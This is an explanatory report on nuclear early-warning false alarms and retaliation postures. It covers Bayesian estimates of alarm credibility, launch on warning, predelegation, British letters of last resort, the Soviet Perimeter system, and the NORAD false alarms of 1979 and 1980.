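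Senators Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the job of deciding whether the country was under attack separate from the job of responding, because the two involve different considerations and both would have to be done under extreme pressure. Blair reports that Strategic Command, which recommends a response to the president, has since taken a larger part in assessing the warning. NORAD still makes its own assessment, but the separation is weaker than the senators wanted.

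### How likely is an attack, given an alarm?

Even a good sensor can produce alarms that are nearly all false, because nuclear attacks are so rare that a small error rate yields many more false alarms than true ones. A calculation with invented but plausible numbers illustrates this.

Suppose that the satellite warning channel raises three serious false alarms a year, or 0.0082 a day. This is close to what NORAD told Hart and Goldwater, who heard that computer and communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year. Suppose also that the satellites would catch 99% of real attacks. The chance that an alarm is genuine then depends on how likely an attack was that day before the alarm sounded. If that prior chance is *p*, the detection rate is *h* and the daily rate of false alarms is *f*, Bayes' theorem gives:

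P(attack, given an alarm) = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose a crisis is so severe that the chance of attack on any given day is one in 1,000. In 100,000 such days there would be 100 attacks, and the satellites would catch 99 of them. On the other 99,900 days there would be about 821 false alarms. About 11% of the 920 alarms would therefore be real. On a calm day, when the chance of attack is one in a million, only about 0.012% of alarms would be real.

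In the crisis example, a radar that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly confirms one in 1,000 of the satellites' false alarms would confirm 94 of the 99 real attacks and, on average, fewer than one of the 821 false alarms. An alarm from both the satellites and the radar would be genuine about 99% of the time.

| Evidence | Calm day | Crisis day |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm yet (the assumed starting chance) | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
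| Satellite alarm alone | 0.012% | 11% |
| Satellite alarm, confirmed by an independent radar | 10% | 99% |
| The same, if 1% of satellite false alarms also corrupt the radar channel | 1% | 91% |

The same warning is therefore much more credible at some times than at others. On a calm day, even an alarm that both sensors confirm is more likely to be false than true. Marsh worried that leaders might hesitate because decades without an attack had made one seem unthinkable, and that the delay could be fatal. On these numbers, though, leaders would be right to hesitate on a calm day.

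American procedure took the political situation into account, but crudely. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in the appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, quote Blair, who wrote in an earlier book that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence. Positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence would already count as positive, so a positive sign from a single sensor could be enough.

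The illustrative figures support the equal weighting, because the chance of a real attack is about the same after one sensor's alarm in a crisis (11%) as after a confirmed alarm on a calm day (10%). But the label "high confidence" is misleading, since few presidents would take it to mean a nine-in-ten chance that nothing was coming. A single satellite alarm would mean an attack 93% of the time only if the chance of attack that day were already one in ten before the alarm.

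Barrett and colleagues also report that in a nuclear crisis NORAD would have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it. An ordinary breakdown could therefore have been mistaken for a sign of attack.

All of these results depend on guesses. Nobody can measure the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day, and in 2016 RAND found that the United States did not appear to use any method consistently to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. If we assume one serious false alarm a year instead of three, the chance that a single satellite alarm in the crisis example is a real attack rises to about 27%.

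The calculation also treats all alarms alike, whereas officers look at what each alarm shows. Marsh notes that a report of many missiles is easier to believe than a report of one. But debris can make four or five missiles look like 30, and simulated data can imitate a mass attack very well.

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) estimated from NORAD's data that if the superpowers relied on launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. Marsh had already criticised a related model by two of them for counting every conference about a possible threat as a false alarm, and for assuming that retaliation would follow automatically if officers failed to resolve the alarm in time. These criticisms make the 50% figure hard to accept as a forecast, because officers could still decline to act, but it is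 more useful as a warning about what would happen if they could not.

### Faults that reach both channels

The last row of the table shows the effect of a common-cause failure, here a single fault that corrupts both warning channels. If such a fault occurs in only 1% of satellite false alarms, the calm-day figure falls from 10% to 1%. In the crisis example, the radar would wrongly confirm about nine false alarms instead of fewer than one.

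Making the sensors independent does more to fix this than improving them or adding more. A perfect radar would never miss an attack or make an error of its own, but if the shared fault remained, it would raise the calm-day figure only from 1.0% to 1.2%. Adding a third sensor as good as the original radar would raise the figure to 99% if all three were fully independent, but would leave it at about 1% if the shared fault could affect the third sensor too.

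Early warning systems share more parts than a diagram of their sensors suggests. Satellite and radar data may pass through the same computer, or reach a commander in the same summary message. Hayes observes that the strategic warning system and the faster system for war zones use the same satellites and ground stations, so a fault or a cyberattack could affect both. People can also introduce a shared error. A commander who already expects an attack may read two ambiguous reports in the same way, and their agreement would then add very little evidence that the attack is real.

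The best protection against false alarms in the American record is separate access to the raw data. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, writes that in both November 1979 and June 1980 officers went back to the satellite and radar data and found no sign of an attack. The faults were in the equipment that processed or passed on the warnings. This check would have failed if the same faults had also altered the sensor readings.

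### The price of a stricter alarm

One way to reduce false alarms is to require stronger evidence before raising an alarm. Suppose a stricter setting cuts the satellites' false alarms tenfold, to about one every three years, but also lowers the share of attacks they detect from 99% to 90%. In the crisis example, the chance that an alarm is genuine would rise from 11% to about 52%, but the satellites would miss one attack in ten instead of one in a hundred.

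Requiring both sensors to agree has a similar drawback. The satellites catch 99% of attacks and the radar 95%, so together they confirm about 94%. Roughly 6% of real attacks would not produce a confirmed alarm.

Marsh concluded that a policy cannot make one kind of error rarer without making the other more common. This is true of setting the alarm threshold on a given set of sensors, but a more accurate sensor can reduce both kinds of error. Spending money on better and more independent sensors can therefore ease the always/never dilemma.

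### What waiting buys and costs

Waiting is valuable because more evidence arrives. In the crisis example, the chance that an attack is under way is 11% after a satellite alarm. If radar then confirms the alarm, the chance rises to 99%. If the radar should have detected the missiles by now but has found nothing, the chance drops to about 0.6%. Waiting a few minutes can therefore make a doubtful case fairly clear, provided the radar is working and is independent of the satellite.

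Many false alarms would also be over by then. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, assumed that officers resolve a display conference in one to six minutes, most often in about three and a half. Officers would usually have time for this during an apparent attack from Russia, but they might not if the missiles appeared to come from a nearby submarine, which is when a president would most need a second sensor.

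Waiting until impact would provide even better evidence, because a computer fault that puts false missiles on a screen cannot destroy a city or a missile field. The United States has satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions, and Hayes notes that they can confirm that someone has used a nuclear weapon.

Waiting gives the attack time to destroy weapons and disrupt command. On Blair's timetable, a president who waits until minute 15 for the radar can still launch the silo missiles. One who waits for the first explosions at minute 27 might be killed, and the country could lose many of those missiles, along with command posts and perhaps the means of sending an order. The severity of these losses depends on how many weapons and leaders can survive. States differ in whether they plan to launch before or after impact.

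Commanders can take some precautions before they know whether a warning is real. SAC could send bomber crews to their aircraft, have them start the engines and, if necessary, have them take off to escape destruction. The bombers could not attack without a further order and, unlike missiles, could be recalled. Hart and Goldwater thought it prudent to take such steps early, even on weak evidence.

These precautions carry a risk of their own, because the other side may detect them. After the false alarms of 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, setting off a chain reaction. A US defence official, unnamed in the National Security Archive's account, could not rule this out, but hoped that the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as the American ones.

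## How do states make sure they can retaliate, and what does each method risk?

A surprise attack could prevent retaliation by destroying a country's weapons, or by killing its leaders and cutting the communications they need to give an order. Launching before the warheads land avoids both dangers. A state that prefers to wait needs weapons that can survive the attack and a way for an order to reach them if the capital is destroyed. Predelegation, the British letters of last resort and the Soviet Perimeter system are ways of supplying that order.

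### Launch on warning

A state that launches on warning fires after its sensors report an attack and before the attacking warheads land. Both superpowers developed the ability to do this during the Cold War. The United States added an option to launch under attack to its war plans in the late 1970s. The National Security Archive reports that Blair thinks this weakened an older safeguard of waiting for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already occurred.

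Launching on warning appeals to a state with a small force. Suppose the state has 100 missiles that can reach its enemy, a surprise attack would destroy 90 percent of them, and the enemy can intercept five. If the state waits, ten missiles survive and five get through. If it launches on warning, 95 get through. It could instead build 300 more missiles and wait, and then 40 would survive and 35 would get through. But building them would take years and a lot of money.

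A state that launches on warning risks retaliating for an attack that is not happening. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so a correction that arrives even a minute after launch is too late to stop the strike.

American governments have tried to keep the option of launching under attack without depending on it. In October 1981 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 13, instructing the forces "not to rely on launching our nuclear forces in an irrevocable manner" when they learned of a Soviet missile attack. They still had to be ready to launch bombers, which they could recall. The Biden administration took a similar position in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which said the United States could launch under attack but that its forces were meant to withstand a first strike. This is a policy for sizing the arsenal, and it does not stop a president from launching early.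 A president with only minutes to decide, and with advisers warning that the silo missiles may soon be destroyed, might feel strong pressure to do so.

### Riding out an attack

A state can wait for the first explosions before retaliating if enough of its weapons will survive them. Submarines are the usual means, because an enemy cannot target them without finding them. Few need to survive, because each carries many warheads. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, each missile on an American submarine carries four or five warheads on average. With 20 missiles, one submarine carries roughly 90 warheads.

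Britain has kept at least one missile submarine at sea since 1969, and since 1998 the one on patrol has normally needed several days' notice to fire. The British government can accept this delay because it does not expect an enemy to find the submarine. France also depends mainly on submarines. India's declared policy is to retaliate only after a nuclear attack. Russia, China and North Korea also have missiles on trucks, which move around or hide in tunnels.

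Waiting removes most of the danger from false alarms, but a state that waits could fail to retaliate if its weapons were easier to find than it believed. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, in which military researchers worried that American AI could help locate and strike China's missiles. Such a fear can change a state's posture even if it is exaggerated, because a government that doubts it can hide its missiles has a reason to fire them sooner.

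Surviving weapons are useless unless their crews receive an order to fire. Seawater blocks most radio signals, so submerged submarines depend on very low frequencies, which require huge antennas on land or an aircraft trailing a wire several kilometres long. The land antennas are easy targets. An enemy that could not find the submarines might still hope to stop them from retaliating by killing the leaders who give the orders and destroying the transmitters that send them.

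### Eisenhower's instructions

Predelegation meets this danger by authorising commanders in advance to fire if an attack comes. In May 1957 President Eisenhower approved an authorisation for senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to get a decision from the president or a lawful successor. Detailed instructions followed in 1959, covering attacks on the United States and on major American forces abroad.

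A commander who cannot reach the president may not know why. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate facing substantial Soviet military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if communications failed at either end. A broken cable or a radio blackout could therefore have the same effect as the president's death.

Kennedy nevertheless left the arrangement in place, and President Johnson renewed it in 1964. According to notes of a White House meeting in October 1968, the instructions by then called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States was attacked and nobody could find the president, even if the attack was conventional or an accident. Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendations to allow a limited response, treat the two countries separately and answer a conventional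 attack without nuclear weapons. No public document settles whether any American commander holds such authority today.

North Korea has gone further in public. Under a law of September 2022, its forces must launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers their command system. The law does not make clear who would decide whether an attack met that condition, or whether officers already have the authority and means to act. Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, can use the threat to warn enemies that killing him would not prevent retaliation. But a conventional strike on a headquarters, or a mistaken report of one, could also start a nuclear war.

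### Letters of last resort

British prime ministers leave written instructions on whether to retaliate. Each new prime minister handwrites the same letter to the commanders of the four missile submarines, and each boat carries its copy in a safe. The commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government and killed both the prime minister and any deputy named to decide. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

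The options in a prime minister's letter to a submarine commander reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, using the commander's own judgement and placing the submarine under an ally's command. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, later said he would have retaliated if he had thought it necessary. Only the prime minister who wrote a letter, and anyone they confided in, knows what it contains.

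The letters keep the choice with an elected leader, unlike Eisenhower's instructions, which left it to a general. But the prime minister has to choose without knowing who will attack, why, or what retaliation could still achieve. The commander, aboard a submarine designed to stay hidden and silent, has to establish that the government is gone. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting, but the navy keeps the full procedure secret. The commander has little reason to hurry, because the submarine is safe for the moment and a long patrol allows time to gather more evidence. Retaliation could also fail because a letter may tell the commander not to fire. An enemy cannot count on that, so keeping the letters secret preserves some deterrence whatever the prime minister has written.

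### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter in the 1980s because its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them and wreck their central command. The National Security Archive describes the system as semi-automatic. If contact with political and military leaders was lost and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would transmit launch orders in flight to missiles in their silos.

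The command rockets are the best-established part of the system. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes a test in November 1984 in which a command rocket triggered the launch of an intercontinental missile. The book draws on the recollections of Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on the system. The Soviet Union put the system on duty soon after the test. From the 1960s until 1991, the United States also kept radio transmitters on a few of its missiles to broadcast launch orders if other communications failed, but American commanders had to decide to use them.

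Most of what is known about the bunker crew's duties comes from former insiders, because Russia has not released the operating orders. According to Yarynich, the leadership first had to switch the system on during a crisis. The crew was then to launch the rockets only if it lost contact with the General Staff and sensors detected light, radiation and ground shock that indicated nuclear explosions.

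Perimeter probably relied on a human crew, although it is often called a doomsday machine that would fire by itself. Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a version without a crew, but that the leadership rejected it. Other veterans, interviewed after the Cold War, disagreed about how automatic the system was, but there is no good public evidence that a fully automatic version ever went on duty. It is less certain how much the crew could have contributed. The officers would have had no superior to consult and little information beyond what the system gave them, and their standing orders would already have told them what to do. Blair was uneasy that Perimeter left launch orders to so few people with so much automation around them.

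Yarynich thought Perimeter could have reduced the pressure to launch on warning. A Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning could turn the system on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack proved real. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter the United States from trying a decapitating strike.

Perimeter's present condition is also uncertain. General Sergei Karakaev, the head of Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that it was still on duty. He presumably knew, but he also had an interest in enemies believing it.

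| Method | What it secures | Error it invites | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Silo missiles, and an order from living leaders | Retaliation for an attack that is not happening | The United States and Russia keep the option |
| Riding out an attack | Time to confirm the attack | No retaliation, if weapons or communications do not survive | Britain, France, India |
| Predelegation | An order after the leaders' death | A commander misreads the situation or a loss of contact | The United States from 1957 |
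| Letters of last resort | A leader's choice after the leader's death | A commander mistakes silence for destruction | Britain |
| Perimeter | An order after the command system's destruction | A small crew acts on false signs of an attack | The Soviet Union, then Russia |

### Should missiles stay ready to launch?

The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) gives the main argument for keeping the Minuteman missiles ready to fire within minutes. An attacker has less to gain because it can never be sure of destroying the missiles on the ground. The United States may launch them before the attacker's warheads arrive.

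Part of this benefit does not depend on quick launch. The Minuteman force has 450 silos, including about 50 without missiles. If Russia aimed two warheads at each, it would use 900, which is 58% of the 1,550 that it could deploy under the New START treaty, and it would still face the American submarines. An attacker would have to use warheads on the silos even if the United States planned to absorb the attack before retaliating. Readiness to launch adds the possibility that those warheads would hit silos whose missiles had already left. The value of this added uncertainty depends mainly on how safe the submarines are. If an enemy learned to track them, the silo missiles would matter far more.

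The argument against keeping missiles ready to launch is that it lets leaders make an irreversible decision during the few minutes when the evidence is poorest. A false warning is much less dangerous if the missiles take at least a day to launch.

Critics have therefore proposed taking the missiles off alert, or de-alerting them. Technicians could open a safety switch in each silo, remove a part that the missile needs to fly, or store the warheads elsewhere. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert, together with 450 older Minuteman missiles that were due for retirement. The bombers are still off alert, and the Federation of American Scientists estimates that crews could load weapons stored at the bomber bases within days or weeks.

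The first Trump administration rejected de-alerting in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. It argued that missiles off alert would be vulnerable to a first strike and that the United States would have to rush to make them ready in a crisis. The other side would see the rush and might take it for preparation to attack. If both sides had de-alerted, each would also fear that the other would be ready first.

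The size of this problem depends on the measure. A visit to change a Minuteman missile's codes can take 20 hours. If restoring each missile took as long, 20 teams working without a break would need nearly 17 days to restore 400 missiles. A leader could not launch most of the force by mistake during that time, but satellites could detect the convoys going from silo to silo. A safety switch would be much quicker to reverse, but harder for outsiders to verify. No measure combines a long delay, easy verification and a discreet return to readiness.

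Supporters of de-alerting reply that a race to re-alert matters little if winning it brings no great advantage. As long as each side has submarines at sea that the other cannot destroy, an attack on half-ready silos would still bring devastating retaliation. This argument is good for the United States but weaker for Russia, which keeps fewer submarines at sea and depends more on land-based missiles. A Russian government would therefore give up more by agreeing to the same measure.

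### A delayed response

James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who commanded NORAD, wants to keep the missiles ready but give the president an option besides launching immediately or doing nothing. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019) calls this "decide under attack". The president would order a response by submarines, any bombers that had taken off and any surviving land-based missiles, to begin a few hours later. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed the president, the forces would still carry it out.

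Winnefeld considers four cases. Launching at once follows the plan if the attack is real, but starts a nuclear war if the warning is false. Doing nothing avoids that war, but may leave a real attack unanswered. A delayed order works either way, if somebody can cancel it when the warning is false. A president who survived a real attack could also change the response to suit what the enemy had done.

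Winnefeld says the plan would fail only if a false warning and a delayed order coincided with the loss of the whole command system, or with the president being incapacitated when no successor was available. Winnefeld thinks the odds of this are minuscule, but that a president is highly likely to be uncertain at the vital moment, as many exercises have shown.

This is convincing if the failures are independent, but less so if one cause could produce several of them. Winnefeld accepts that a cyberattack might create a false warning, and an intruder capable of that might also be able to disrupt the cancellation message. A submarine under a delayed launch order also fires if it hears nothing, whereas one under a normal order to wait does not. This makes the plan much like a weapon with a human on the loop. A single submarine with a broken receiver could start the war after everyone else had stood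 down. Requiring a second message to confirm the launch would remove this risk, but then an enemy could block retaliation by cutting communications, which is the problem the plan was meant to solve.

Winnefeld answers two other objections. The first is that bombers already offer a response the president can recall, but they carry only part of the arsenal, are rarely on alert and might not survive. The second is that the plan would make land-based missiles unnecessary. Winnefeld thinks they would still be needed, because they insure against a technical failure in the other forces and allow an immediate launch when the attack is certain. Keeping that option also keeps some of the danger, since a false warning can be very convincing. The proposal would help a president who doubts a warning, but not one who is certain that a false warning is real.

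### American and Russian postures in 2026

The second Trump administration has not published a new statement on launch under attack. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that there would be no formal posture review because the 2018 one was sufficient, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). The 2018 review's argument against de-alerting is therefore still the best guide to official thinking.

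The Pentagon is instead conducting a narrower review of nuclear strategy. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that Colby and the head of Strategic Command previewed it in August. They wanted more options for limited nuclear use and said that declared policy on when the country might use nuclear weapons would not change. Colby also considers a regional nuclear war a greater danger than a surprise mass strike, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026). This judgement weakens the case for accepting the risks of launch on warning, which is designed for a mass strike, though Colby has not drawn that conclusion.

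American plans have long included "damage limitation", which means destroying as many enemy nuclear weapons as possible before they can be used. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that this gives Russia and China a reason to fire early in a crisis, before American weapons arrive. Colby reportedly wants to give the requirement less emphasis. Dropping it on paper would only partly reassure Russia and China, since the United States would still have the same accurate missiles.

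Russia openly keeps the option to launch on warning. In 2018 President Putin described Russian strategy as a "reciprocal counterstrike", launched once the warning system had established that missiles were on their way to Russia. The nuclear policy he approved in November 2024 lists conditions that could lead to nuclear use, including reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies, and attacks on facilities Russia needs for nuclear retaliation. The new version also covers a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the Russian border. Such a launch is harder to assess from warning data than a ballistic missile launch, because many of these weapons can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads.

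New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers. It never regulated how quickly either country could fire them, so its end did not directly change any launch posture. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped exchanging data and notifications, and the United States had responded in kind. Under a separate 1988 agreement, the two countries tell each other about ballistic missile launches in advance. That agreement did not depend on New START, and Russia said in 2023 that it would keep to it.

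The indirect effect could be larger. The Federation of American Scientists expects both governments to plan for the worst now that there are no caps. About half of the 400 Minuteman missiles could carry three warheads each instead of one, for a total of up to 800, though the change would take much time and money. A silo with three warheads is a more attractive target than a silo with one because a single hit destroys all three, and its owner has more reason to launch before the hit. Liang reports that Congress has already told the Pentagon to plan for adding warheads. In a small step the other way, the two countries agreed within hours of the treaty's expiry to restore a high-level military dialogue suspended since 2021, The Moscow Times (2026) reported. A working channel lets officers ask the other side about an ambiguous launch.

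### China's move towards launch on warning

For decades China planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with a small force, but its leaders have come to doubt that enough of it would survive. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) finds in Chinese sources that the main reason for the recent expansion is fear of American weapons that can strike China's missiles, combined with American missile defences. China has built some 320 new silos since 2020. Submarines have been a weaker alternative. In July 2026 China tested what was probably a JL-2 submarine missile to its full range for the first time. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the JL-2 cannot reach the continental United States from waters near China, but the Pentagon estimates that the longer-range JL-3 has replaced it on the submarines.

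The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) provides the fullest official evidence of a change in posture. It describes an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which would let China launch before an enemy's warheads explode. Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Large radars can then check the alert. In December 2024 Chinese forces fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as such a counterstrike would require.

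Some of this rests on American intelligence that outsiders cannot check. The Pentagon judged that China had probably loaded more than 100 silos. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that the Federation of American Scientists had not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm this, though the Pentagon may have other sources. The December salvo had also received very little public reporting. Corruption had left some silos with faulty lids, a serious defect in a force that must fire within minutes.

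China's account supports part of the American one. The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) confirms that China is improving its early warning and "rapid response". It also repeats China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first and to strike "only after being attacked". Overall, there is strong evidence that China is building the means to launch on warning, but much weaker evidence that its leaders have decided to use them that way, or that they keep missiles on alert in peacetime.

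Chinese military writers have suggested that launch on warning is compatible with no first use, because the enemy would have fired first. That holds only if the warning is true. If China launched in response to a false alarm, it would unknowingly break its pledge.

The risk is greater because China and the United States have no agreement to tell each other about missile launches. China has one with Russia, and it voluntarily told the United States before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. But according to Korda, the Pentagon thinks China has no interest in a formal agreement with the United States.

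## What happened in the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980?

The moon could trigger a false missile warning from the Greenland radar in October 1960 because a radar measures distance by timing echoes. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent many more pulses. If a computer matches the echo to one of those later pulses, it places the object far too close. According to the National Security Archive, officers quickly understood that the report was false.

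A radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon raised a similar alarm at about four in the morning on 3 October 1979. It indicated with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land in the sea 150 nautical miles off the coast. The Pentagon war room telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Later that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that it was "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat its confidence in the system and to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

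At that point, the rules required the duty officer to call Brzezinski, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officer considered calling but did not, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing. Two days later, Odom wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that nobody had yet found the cause. A falling Soviet space object now looked less likely, and the radar's software should have been able to distinguish one from a missile. A year later, Hart and Goldwater nevertheless blamed the false warning on a falling rocket.

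### 9 November 1979

The next alarm came from NORAD's own computers. NORAD was bringing a new system, the 427M, into service at its underground headquarters in Colorado and testing the system with software that simulated a Soviet missile attack. On 9 November 1979, some of the simulated data reached the live warning displays. This lasted three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. The system passed warnings on automatically, so the simulated attack also appeared on screens at SAC and in the Pentagon. A later posting by the National Security Archive gives the number of missiles as 1,400.

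The realistic simulation showed an all-out strike on American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, according to Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015). Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD's staff could not immediately recognise it as false. Brown's report is attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

The senior officer on duty in the Pentagon war room called a Threat Assessment Conference, one level below the conference that includes the president. Ten fighters took off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could direct a nuclear war, also took off, without Carter or Brown on board. The fighters carried no nuclear weapons and returned after a few minutes, according to the State Department's *TNF* (1979), a telegram with instructions for American diplomats on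 briefing the NATO allies.

Within a minute, officers at SAC and in the Pentagon noticed that their direct sensor data did not match the display. The infrared satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had found none of the more than 200 submarine missiles on NORAD's screen. Brown wrote that it took less than six minutes to establish that the warning was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation says NORAD's own assessment took eight minutes.

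Accounts differ on whether the alarm put nuclear forces on higher alert. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force, and the State Department told the allies much the same. Brown's report is probably the better evidence. He had an interest in defending the system, but he was writing secretly to the president, within two weeks of the event.

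### The "wrong tape" and the night call

Investigators never confirmed newspaper reports, based on Pentagon briefings, that a NORAD employee had loaded a training tape into the computer by mistake. A NORAD review board spent four months on the incident and ran its last test in February 1980. General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, then wrote in a letter, since published by the National Security Archive, that the board could not reproduce the exact failure and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

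The press correctly reported that the data came from a recorded test, but the story of a careless employee left out an earlier funding decision. NORAD officers told Senator Hart in December 1979 that they had recognized the danger of running tests on the live system. They had asked for a separate test computer but had not received the funds.

The best-known story about the alarm is also doubtful. In a memoir, the former CIA director Robert Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to say there were 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Brzezinski had not woken his wife because he thought everyone would be dead within half an hour.

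In 2012 the National Security Archive dated these calls to 9 November 1979, but Kimball places them on 3 June 1980. The June date fits better, because that alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington and produced false counts made up mostly of 2s and 0s, like Gates's figure of 2,200. But papers that the Archive posted in 2020 raise doubt about whether Odom made the calls at all. Odom wrote of the Pentagon's conference on 3 June, "I monitored the call last night – eerie". This would be a strange description if he had told Brzezinski about an attack three times that night. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski himself, so it may have some basis, but it is weak evidence of what happened on either date.

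### Brezhnev's protest

On 13 November, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter in an oral message, which Secretary of State Cyrus Vance passed on that day. The message called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" (Vance, 1979). Press reports that neither Carter nor Brown had heard about the incident at the time also alarmed Brezhnev. He said this meant the world could come to the edge of a precipice without American leaders knowing, and that errors in such matters had to be excluded, "not 99, but all 100 per cent".

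Carter's advisers disagreed about how to read Brezhnev's message. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, thought it was the start of a propaganda campaign, timed to influence NATO's December decision on deploying new missiles in Europe. Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the Americans could hardly blame the Soviets for worrying. He wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Both men could have been right, since the Soviets could have been worried and still used the alert for propaganda.

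The United States replied on 4 December, calling Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisting that its forces were under reliable control. The Soviet embassy answered that Moscow had raised the matter out of "profound and natural concern".

### Test data passes as real again

Brown had assured Carter that the November error could not happen again, because nobody would connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) reports that test data were taken as real twice more within four months. On 5 March a computer at a radar site that was not yet in service treated a simulated missile as real. On 6 March someone set a switch wrongly at a satellite ground station in Australia. Two Pentagon memoranda written the next day differ on whether staff in Australia made the mistake or staff in Colorado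 gave the wrong instruction.

No forces reacted on either day. Everyone involved in the test on 6 March had known about it for 72 hours and was already on a shared telephone line. Lights in NORAD's command centre also showed that a test was in progress. Because of these precautions, no one believed the false alarm when it occurred.

### How a line check became an attack

The alarms of May and June 1980 had a different cause. After NORAD's main computers analysed the sensor data, a minicomputer turned the results into messages for the other command posts. It sent messages continuously so that the posts could tell the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles.

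A 46-cent chip in the minicomputer then began replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so that 000 might become 002 or 200. In binary code 0 and 2 differ by a single digit (0000 and 0010), so one faulty element would have been enough to cause the error. The 2s appeared at random, in different parts of the message and at different command posts.

NORAD sent the message continuously so that a broken line would be noticed. But the message was in effect an attack warning with the number of missiles set to zero, so a fault that changed the number turned it into a report of an attack. If NORAD had sent a plain test phrase during quiet periods instead, the same fault would probably have only garbled it.

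NORAD could not see the error because the data on its own screens came by another route, and it had no display of what it was sending to the others. Brown explained this to Carter in a memorandum of 7 June, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980).

The first false display appeared on 28 May. For six seconds SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, and at nearly the same time the screen at the alternate command centre in Maryland showed 9,000. A chip that changed zeros to 2s does not explain the second figure. The episode ended too quickly for anyone to act, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

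### 3 June 1980, minute by minute

*3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD talking paper, lists the events of 3 June by the minute. Most of the other details come from Brown's memorandum and the senators' report. Budura and the senators give different hours, so the times below use the hour from the senators' report, in Washington time, and the minutes from Budura.

| Time | On the screens | What people did |
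|---|---|---|
| 02:21 | The Pentagon's screen briefly shows missiles that pose no threat | Nobody acts |
| 02:25 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | SAC staff telephone NORAD, which has detected no launches |
| 02:27 | | SAC's duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 02:28–02:29 | SAC's screen clears | NORAD reports all clear; SAC's commander has the crews stop their engines but stay on board |
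| 02:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles | |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles | |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's screen soon shows 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which have already landed | The Pentagon duty officer calls a Missile Display Conference |
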